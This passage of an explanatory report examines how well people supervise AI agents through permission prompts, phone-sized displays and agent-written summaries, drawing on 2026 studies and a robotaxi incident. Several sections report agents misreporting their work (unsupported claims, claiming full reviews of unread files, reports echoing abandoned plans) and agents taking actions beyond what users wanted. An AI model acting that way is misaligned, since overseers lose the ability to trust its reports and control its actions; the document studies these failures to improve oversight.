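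Tablets also did well in a test of finding aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) inside the skull. In *Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine*, six radiologists each read 60 scans on both a tablet and a medical workstation, three months apart so they would be less likely to remember the answers. The device made no significant difference to how many aneurysms they found, how many healthy scans they correctly cleared, or how efficiently they worked. Six readers may be too few to detect a small difference, but are probably enough to detect one as large as Singh and colleagues found.

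Several features of these tasks make a small screen less of a handicap:

- The doctor has a specific question, such as whether the patient has appendicitis. *Usability of Mobile Solutions Intended for Diagnostic Images*, a review, lists others that researchers have tested on mobile devices, including whether the lungs show signs of tuberculosis and how much bone is available for a dental implant.
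- The software sends the scan itself, not a summary of it. A CT scan is a stack of images, each of which fits on the screen, and the reader can enlarge any part.
- Years of training have taught the doctor what an abnormal scan looks like and where to look for it.
- Half the scans in both experiments showed the condition, so the doctors had reason to expect it. Harmful proposals from a good agent are much rarer, and people tend to miss rare targets more often.

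Some approvals are similar, such as checking the items and the total before a purchase, but a programmer reviewing the leaking push must search the diff for a fault that could take any form.

Doctors do less well on phones when they receive only part of the evidence. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics* reviews how surgeons use services such as WhatsApp, including to look at pictures of scans sent by colleagues. They can enlarge a picture but can't view the scan from another angle or adjust it as they could in the imaging software. In one of the reviewed studies, most participants missed a hip fracture even after enlarging the image. The surgeons' screens may have been no smaller than the emergency physicians', but a copied picture contains less information than the scan.

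Regulators have been cautious even about software that shows the whole scan. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* describes two mobile viewers that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for use only when a doctor has no access to a workstation. One of them includes a test of the doctor's working conditions, in which the doctor has to tap a patch slightly lighter or darker than the rest of the screen. If the doctor can't find the patch, the lighting is too poor to judge a scan.

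### The place and the habit

People often use their phones in noisy or crowded places, which might matter more than screen size. Ohme, Searles and de Vreese (2022), in *Information processing on smartphones in public versus private*, tested this by changing the place and keeping the phone the same. Their 138 participants scrolled through a news feed in either a busy student cafeteria or a quiet laboratory.

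Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people in the cafeteria looked at the posts for longer. They recalled less of what they had read but answered more quiz questions correctly, and Ohme and colleagues could not fully explain why. People may concentrate harder on a screen to shut out the noise around them. The result is evidence against assuming that everyone pays less attention in a public place.

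The cafeteria tested only mild distraction, however, because participants sat at a table with the phone in a dock and did not have to watch where they were walking or respond to anyone. Ohme and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which people paid less attention to a mobile device in public than in a laboratory, and looked away from it most often on a busy street. A programmer who gets an approval request while crossing a road is more like the people on that street than like the students in the cafeteria.

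Haste is a separate problem, since people can be in a hurry anywhere. Salmerón and colleagues report that in an earlier meta-analysis, reading on a screen instead of paper put people at a greater disadvantage when their time was limited. Most of those screens were computer screens, so this doesn't show that haste does more harm on a phone than on a computer.

Habit could also make people check less carefully on phones. The "shallowing hypothesis" holds that people get used to reading short pieces quickly on digital devices, and then read longer or more important texts the same way. If so, someone might skim a diff on a phone because that is how they read everything else there, even with a large screen and plenty of time. The evidence is mixed. The hypothesis predicts that older students, who use social media more, should lose more comprehension than young children when they read on a screen.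 Salmerón and colleagues found signs of this in some of their comparisons, but earlier meta-analyses did not.

Small screens may even make people more careful. Dunaway and colleagues cite research in which people processed information more systematically on smaller screens, while larger ones encouraged them to rely on quick impressions. Some participants in the Nielsen Norman Group's test also said they preferred phones because the devices helped them shut out distractions. Neither finding shows that people catch more errors on a phone, but both suggest that not every phone user reads carelessly.

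Some differences between devices may come from what people have learned to do on each. Zhuo and colleagues point out that most phishing training is designed for computers and teaches people to hover over a link to check its address before clicking. Someone with that training may know to check an address but not how to do it on a phone. Similarly, programmers who review diffs every day at a desk may never have learned where to find the full command or the destination in a phone app.

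## How often do people catch a bad action when an AI agent asks permission?

In 2026, two companies and two research groups reported how well or how carefully people supervise AI agents. Their figures come mainly from coding tools on ordinary computers, so they serve as a baseline for judging how much a smaller screen might weaken supervision.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the prompts.

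Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the human reviewer. The classifier is a language model that decides whether to allow or block each action. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

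| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers rarely caught what the classifier missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

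Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Since each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people, not the same people over time. If the vendor timed the swap by the clock, people who approved quickly would have seen more prompts before it, so the late group may have been hastier from the start.

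In most of these misses, the dangerous command was in the prompt, so the testers must have skipped it, misunderstood it or not cared.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had good reason not to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and deleting a database in a test environment harms nobody. In the simple model of checking, a reviewer who expects no loss shouldn't spend any time on a check.

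Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that people may be much more careful when they have something of their own to protect. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 53% of participants ignored a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did. In another study, 46% of participants said they had clicked past a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Programmers protecting their own work may therefore refuse considerably more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

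But the commands were also unusually easy to judge. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, whereas the push that leaks a password uses the same command as a harmless push. Reviewers would probably catch fewer actions like that push, even if they had a stake in the project.

How much the testers knew about programming is also unclear. The text of Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes a chart caption that calls them "paid developers". Willison finds it easy to believe that an automatic check beats constant approvals, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of how well it resists hidden malicious instructions.

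Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default when it published the comparison, so it had an interest in the result. It had also designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, which are probably much like the commands in the test. The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In that article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

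The classifier may also have had more evidence than the testers. It reads the user's messages along with the agent's commands, and the August version checks whether a push is going to a public or a private repository. A programmer can't tell which it is from a phone card that shows only the nickname `origin`.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts in general, their d′ was about 0.8, slightly lower than the d′ for the poor display in the earlier example. Without the missing rate, the fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because testers may have become worse at recognising danger or less willing to refuse commands in general.

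Anthropic also looked at real projects, where users did have something to lose. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also leave out harm that the safety systems did not flag.

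### What a 97% approval rate can tell

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. Amazon found almost the same rate for its coding agent, Kiro. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that, in a one-week sample of command-line sessions, the agent asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls (single steps such as running a command or editing a file), and users approved 97.1% of the requests. They therefore refused about 5 of every 1,000 tool calls.

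These approval rates alone are weak evidence of how well people catch harmful actions, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses more requests than necessary and may still miss every harmful one. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
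|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Catches as many as Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 28.6 | 97% |
| Catches none | 0 | 30 | 97% |

A high approval rate would be more worrying if harmful requests were common. If one request in ten were harmful, someone who refused only 3% of requests could stop at most 30% of the harmful ones. Neither company has published the share of its agent's requests that are harmful, so we can't tell from their figures whether people catch all, some or none of them.

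Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but a refusal is weak evidence that someone spotted a danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

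The approval rates also leave out actions that nobody reviewed. In Amazon's sample, 13.4% of sessions began with approvals switched off, as do a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, because an agent that may run any Python program can do nearly everything the user can. People who dislike the prompts most may be the most likely to turn them off, which would make the remaining users look more careful than users as a whole.

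### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review the code an agent writes, and how often they approve seven types of action without close review. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 64 (61%) said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, but the difference was not significant.

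Developers have reason to treat reviewing code and approving commands as separate tasks. Code stays in the project, where they and their colleagues can check it later. A command may delete a file or send data to a website without leaving any trace in the code, so a programmer who relies on the final code review will miss some of the most harmful mistakes.

People were somewhat more careful with the most sensitive actions. In the survey, 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one use the internet or other connected services without close review. Developers who inspected diffs also looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may give people something concrete to check before they approve.

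Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. These developers may rely on other protections, or watch the agent as it works and interrupt it when something looks wrong. The survey can't show which, or whether they approved more bad actions.

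All these answers describe what people believe they do. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be sensible, so the 61% is not an error rate. The sample was not representative of all developers, and the researchers discarded many of the original 583 responses for appearing careless, duplicated or automated.

The laboratory study by Dissanayake and colleagues is better evidence of how many errors people miss when they review the code itself. Participants had the full code on a desktop, with the requirements and a place to run tests, but found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

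Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to the repair, but reading and testing code also takes minutes, and people spend much less time on most permission prompts.

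The developers in the survey wanted more than a better prompt. Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, and 175 people gave usable answers:

- 66% wanted agents to be more reliable, for example by understanding the project and checking their own work.
- 35% wanted to see what the agent was doing and why.
- 34% wanted limits, such as control over which files an agent may read or change.
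- 19% wanted mistakes to be easy to contain or undo. One developer asked that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong".

Some answers fell into more than one group, and 59% mentioned at least one of the last three. Limits and a way to undo mistakes would protect people even when they approve an action without reading it. Seeing what an agent is doing helps only people who look, and a small screen makes looking harder.

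### Why people stop reading

Habituation is one likely reason people miss dangerous commands. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain forms a model of something it sees repeatedly and compares each new sight with that model. If the new sight seems to match, the person pays less attention to what is there. A permission prompt has the same layout every time, so a dangerous command can look like the harmless one before it.

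Vance and colleagues tested this on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. A warning before each download listed what the app could do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could do one of four things, such as delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on the four before starting.

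At first, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those randomly assigned to see a design that kept changing rejected 76%. Boredom might explain part of the decline in both groups, but it can't easily explain the difference between them.

This happened with fewer than five warnings on an average weekday, and more than a third of them listed a forbidden permission. People using a coding agent can see dozens of prompts in an afternoon, nearly all harmless, so they face more repetition and have less reason to expect a problem.

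Attention can recover after a break. The students were more likely to reject a forbidden app when they had gone a day or more without a warning. In a separate experiment with brain scans and eye-tracking, attention to warnings recovered partly overnight but still declined over a working week. An obvious failure can also revive attention, though perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between.

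In another experiment, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. Vance and colleagues cite this result from *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues.

But people do heed some warnings. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected data on 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome during ordinary use. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

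| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always right. Identity warnings often appeared because a legitimate site had set up its security badly, so people had learned they could usually ignore them. Chrome users may also have seen the same identity warning more often than Firefox users, because only Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Within Chrome, people clicked past the most common identity error 82% of the time, typically in under two seconds. They clicked past warnings about expired security certificates, which were less common, 57% of the time, and took about a second longer.

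Most of the actions a good agent asks about are harmless, so its permission prompts are more like browser identity warnings than malware warnings. But reviewers have to notice any danger themselves, because a routine permission prompt, unlike a browser warning, doesn't alert them that something may be wrong.

Habituation may not be the main problem with every kind of warning. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people at the moment a real warning appeared. They gave many different reasons for heeding or ignoring it, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. People may not always know why they ignored a warning, but the result gives reason to doubt that novelty alone would fix approval prompts.

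Some people never learn what a prompt means. In October 2011, when Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped. The researchers also surveyed 308 Android users online, and only 3% of those who took a short quiz got all three questions about what permissions allowed right. Habituation can't explain the mistakes of people who had never noticed the list or did not understand it.

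Amazon's new feature asks users for permission less often by having a language model review actions that their own rules don't cover. Giri and Raina report that in an internal trial, about 30% of actions went to the model, which passed about 2% of those on to the user. People therefore had to judge roughly 6 actions in every 1,000, compared with 158 in the earlier sample, although the two samples may not be fully comparable. Fewer requests should reduce habituation. If the model selects well, a larger share of the remaining requests will also be for harmful actions, which should make people more willing to refuse them. Amazon has not reported whether users then catch more bad actions.

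### How much a smaller screen could still cost

If reviewers already catch so few harmful actions, a smaller screen may not reduce that number by much. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 are harmful, a reviewer who performs like Anthropic's testers stops one or two of the 10. On a watch that shows the same card for every action, someone who refuses 3% of requests stops an average of 0.3 harmful actions. Nearly nine harmful actions get through even on the larger screen, and about one more gets through on the watch.

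But an average of 13.6% could arise in different ways. Every tester might have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing the command, or one tester in seven might have read every prompt and caught nearly every danger while the rest read nothing. Anthropic's experiment can't distinguish these cases because each person saw only one planted command. In the second case, reviewing on a watch would make little difference to the inattentive majority, but it would prevent almost all the catches made by the careful minority.

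The careful minority may also matter more than its size suggests, because a company could give the riskiest approvals to its most skilled and attentive reviewers. These reviewers might catch far more than one in seven dangerous commands on a full screen, but they would lose that advantage on a watch.

Someone who gets only a few approval requests a day on their phone may pay more attention to each one than a programmer on their fiftieth prompt. But that depends on what other notifications they get. In an online experiment, people who were used to a frequent, unimportant notification also paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, especially if the two looked alike. Someone who has spent the day dismissing messages and delivery updates may treat an approval request the same way.

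Phones also tend to put details behind an extra tap. In the browser study, people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of identity warnings. Their responses varied considerably with the kind of error in Chrome, which named the error in the warning's main text, but varied little in Firefox, which named it only in a second window. If a phone card puts a push's destination behind a "Details" link, most reviewers will probably decide without seeing the destination.

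## Can a summary stand in for the full record?

Reviewers who won't open a second screen have to decide from the first, which on a phone usually holds a summary. The full trace of an agent's work (the steps, reasoning and evidence a user can look through) is too long to fit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real coding sessions, in which the agent typically took 59 actions and ended with a message making four claims. A summary that short leaves out nearly all of the trace, so its value for oversight depends on whether a reader can notice an error from what remains.

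The most direct evidence comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 participants who checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. The studies compared ways of presenting the agent's work on a computer, but did not compare screen sizes.

### What people missed with the full trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could see the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Many said they would like to leave an agent working and come back later, which is also how people use one from a phone. But nine of the 12 complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps.

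One task asked how much a family of two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. The calculation is simple:

saving = 4 × (price of one day's tickets) − price of the passes

If the guessed youth price is $5 too low, the saving comes out $20 too low, and the result doesn't look odd. In six attempts, the agent guessed the price. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

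The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, because the aquarium's website required residents to tick a box. Only two participants noticed. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Another task was to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts were wrong. In most of those five, the agent had not scrolled down to the recipes under a heading that was already visible. A trace entry such as "looked at the recipe page" would be accurate but would not reveal the mistake.

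Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so these were failures of the person and the agent together. Participants did not always act on the warning signs they noticed. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter versions

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. Participants saw a finished task, the agent's answer and one summary, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Clicking part of a summary opened a screenshot with the relevant detail highlighted.

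- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer and the process in a few sentences, with links to the evidence.
- A list of requirements and assumptions set out what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each condition the agent had met. Below that were choices the agent had made without being told, such as pricing a museum membership that didn't cover guests.

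The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Cited summary | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% (9 of 23) | 52% (12 of 23) | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% (11 of 12) | 83% (10 of 12) | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Average time on wrong answers | 7 min 7 s | 4 min 54 s | 9 min 2 s |
| Average time on right answers | 5 min 20 s | 9 min 34 s | 8 min 12 s |

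The list did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the best format. Each design had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have contained the errors that were hardest to spot. On wrong answers, the flowchart and the list differ by only six judgments. After the study had begun, the researchers also decided to accept "insufficient information" as a correct judgment for some tasks.

People also spent the most time with the list, although the times include thinking aloud and filling in the answers. They consulted the original trace eight times when using the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited summary. Some of the list's success may therefore have come from access to the trace, which a phone user might not have.

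### Why a sensible process reassures people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

The aquarium task shows why checking an agent's process is a poor test of its answer. Anyone would look up the prices of tickets and passes, multiply by four and compare. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it, just as the watch card looks the same for a safe push and a leaking one. Checking the process catches some errors, such as a missing step or an unreliable source. But a capable agent will usually have a sensible plan, so a reviewer can learn little from the plan about whether the answer is right.

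Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for every criterion they had thought of. When several screenshots supported one point, they did not always look at all of them.

Stated assumptions are unusually well suited to a small screen. Readers learn from them about choices they may not have known the agent was making, and can judge them without opening any evidence. For example, a family already knows whether "assumes you do not live in Washington State" is correct.

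Coding agents make many choices of this kind. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. In 27% of them, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44% of those misreadings, the request had left a gap that the agent filled with a plausible guess. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. A line stating the guess could have saved the developer from having to find it in the finished work.

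Readers can't tell whether a list of assumptions is complete. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when the list was short or empty. The researchers had written those lists themselves, but an agent writing its own list would leave out any assumption it failed to identify.

### Faster reviews, but no more errors caught

The third study combined the list with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

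Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Ordinary trace | Combined design | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
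| Confidence (out of 7) when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Going by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and the same number with the combined design. Accuracy was higher with the combined design only because people wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the ordinary trace.

The rise in misplaced confidence could make a missed error more harmful, because a confident reviewer is less likely than a doubtful one to look again or ask a colleague. But each design had only 11 misses, so the size of the rise is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for the time saved includes zero.

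The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had copied the ticks from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick. One participant objected that the agent seemed "100% confident [with] the check mark."

The participants were employees of a large technology company who had used agents before, and every task had a definite answer. Many participants redid part of the task in the browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the designs. The combined design also kept the full trace and added material to it, and every participant read the trace at some point. The study therefore shows how a summary can guide people through a record, but it doesn't measure how well they do with only a summary.

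### When the agent describes its own work

In most products, the agent writes the summary. If the agent has misunderstood the task or what happened, its summary will usually contain the same mistake. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart held only two.

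*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

One of those cases resembles the running example. An agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the user's pull request (a proposal to merge code) was tied to a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository. A summary listing the tests and the push would have been accurate. The user found the problem only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

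Omissions are far more common than false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that an agent's last message referred to about one in eleven of the session's actions, though earlier messages may have covered some of the rest. A good summary must leave out most actions. More troubling, among sessions in which the agent departed from its plan, the further it departed, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of what it had done (ρ = 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank). The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into just six types, such as reading and writing. But someone who approved a plan from a phone and later gets a report that matches it has little reason to look further.

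Some summaries also describe checks that the agent never made. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files containing planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. More capable models were no more open about unread files than less capable models from the same company.

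| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 58% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so admitting one was not a sign of thorough work. The admission was still useful because readers then knew that someone had to check the rest.

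Agents can also delegate parts of a job to other agents, so the final message becomes a summary of summaries. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate, the agents left fewer files unread. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. The researchers deliberately made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. These rates therefore shouldn't be applied to everyday requests.

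Users also complain that agents misreport their own work. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of the episodes they analysed, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10% of the failures users described involved an agent misreporting what it had done. Neither figure includes false reports that nobody noticed.

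*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) offers some evidence in favor of summaries. It found that agents' descriptions of their pull requests were generally close in meaning to the code changes, which suggests that the descriptions are usually on topic. But similarity is a weak test of truth, because adding a false "all tests pass" to a description would barely change how similar it is to the code.

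### When a second model checks the record

A second model can compare the agent's report with the log and flag claims that the log doesn't support. Yang and colleagues built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The published scores imply that about one in five of all the claims were unfaithful, compared with about one in 30 of those the checker didn't flag.

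The result depended on careful instructions. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success with an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. A second model can thus accept too many of the first model's claims, even when it has the log.

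These tests measured only the checkers and left out the people who would read their warnings. *HANSEL* (2026) tested people with a tool that uses a second model to pick out the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlight the relevant passages. Fourteen participants each judged eight answers, half with the tool and half with an ordinary display of the answer, its sources and the agent's steps.

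The results were much like those of the third Magentic-UI study. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 without it. Participants handled 19 of 28 wrong answers correctly with the tool and 17 of 28 without it, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 out of 7 without the tool to 6.1 with it.

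The tool cut the record from about five pages per task to just over two, partly by leaving out blocked pages and abandoned plans. But a reader might want to know that the agent had tried the official site and failed. About 16% of the highlighted passages were irrelevant or did not appear on the page. Six participants also found the embedded pages too small to read, though two of them blamed the study's remote-control software. All six opened the pages in a full browser window, which is larger than a phone can display.

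The information a second model shows reviewers seems to matter more than whether they have a second model at all. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested people's fact-checking with various kinds of AI help, concentrating on 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure. Without help, people were right 71% of the time when the AI's verdict was correct and 62% when it was wrong. Search results and word-for-word quotations raised the first figure to 79% and left the second essentially unchanged, at 64%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised the first figure to 86%, but when the AI was wrong, it made people significantly less accurate than they were without help.

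A reader given a verdict may accept it without making the judgment that quotations would require. A green tick is a verdict, which may help explain the misplaced confidence in the Magentic-UI study. The benefit of quotations may not last. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the full set of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were with no help.

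Explanations have mixed effects. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. On law school admission test questions, though, people who saw explanations were the best at overruling the AI's mistakes. As in the maze experiments, explanations may help most when readers can easily check them.

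Letting people question a second model may help more than giving them a fixed summary. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the work of an AI research system. Reviewers who could question a separate audit agent with access to the full record reported these errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and code. The audit agent was also very good at finding inserted errors on its own, so the reviewers may mostly have passed on its findings.

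An experiment planned in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) would compare the options more directly. Reviewers of agents' pull requests would see the diff alone, the raw record of the agent's work, or evidence extracted from that record. The main measure would be how often they approve incorrect changes, not their overall accuracy.

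## What can a remote reviewer send back?

A small interface can restrict both the evidence that reaches the reviewer and the reply that reaches the agent. Most replies a reviewer might want to send fall into five kinds, shown here for the programmer whose agent wants to push a branch containing a password.

| Reply | What the programmer might send | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes, that server is public." | The agent learns a fact and decides what to do with it |
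| Refuse | "Don't push." | Blocks one action |
| Amend | "Take the password out, then push." | Replaces the action with a better one |
| Ask for more | "Show me the changed lines." | Postpones the decision |
| Stop | "End the whole job." | Blocks this action and everything after it |

If the only options are Allow and Don't Allow, a reviewer who wants to amend an action can only refuse it without giving a reason, and one who wants to stop the AI can only refuse a single action.

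A reviewer who can't ask for more information can lose time even when they choose sensibly. Suppose the programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that a push is harmful. A leak would take 600 minutes of work to deal with, and a needless refusal would waste 10. Allowing the push then loses 60 minutes on average and refusing it loses 9, so the programmer should refuse, although nine in ten such pushes are harmless. If the programmer could ask for the diff and settle the matter in two minutes, the average loss would fall from nine minutes to two.

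A reviewer may also send nothing, so the system needs a rule for what to do when no reply comes. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes one for driverless trucks. If a truck requests help and no remote specialist responds, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an empty Waymo robotaxi that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three other vehicles drove past it. The car sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle went past, the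 assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

"No" is usually the cautious reply when an agent asks for permission, but here it let the car proceed. The prompt also combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The reply alone doesn't show which one the assistant got wrong. A reply such as "school bus, signals off" would have given investigators more information. It might also have given the car's software a specific claim to check against its own camera images.

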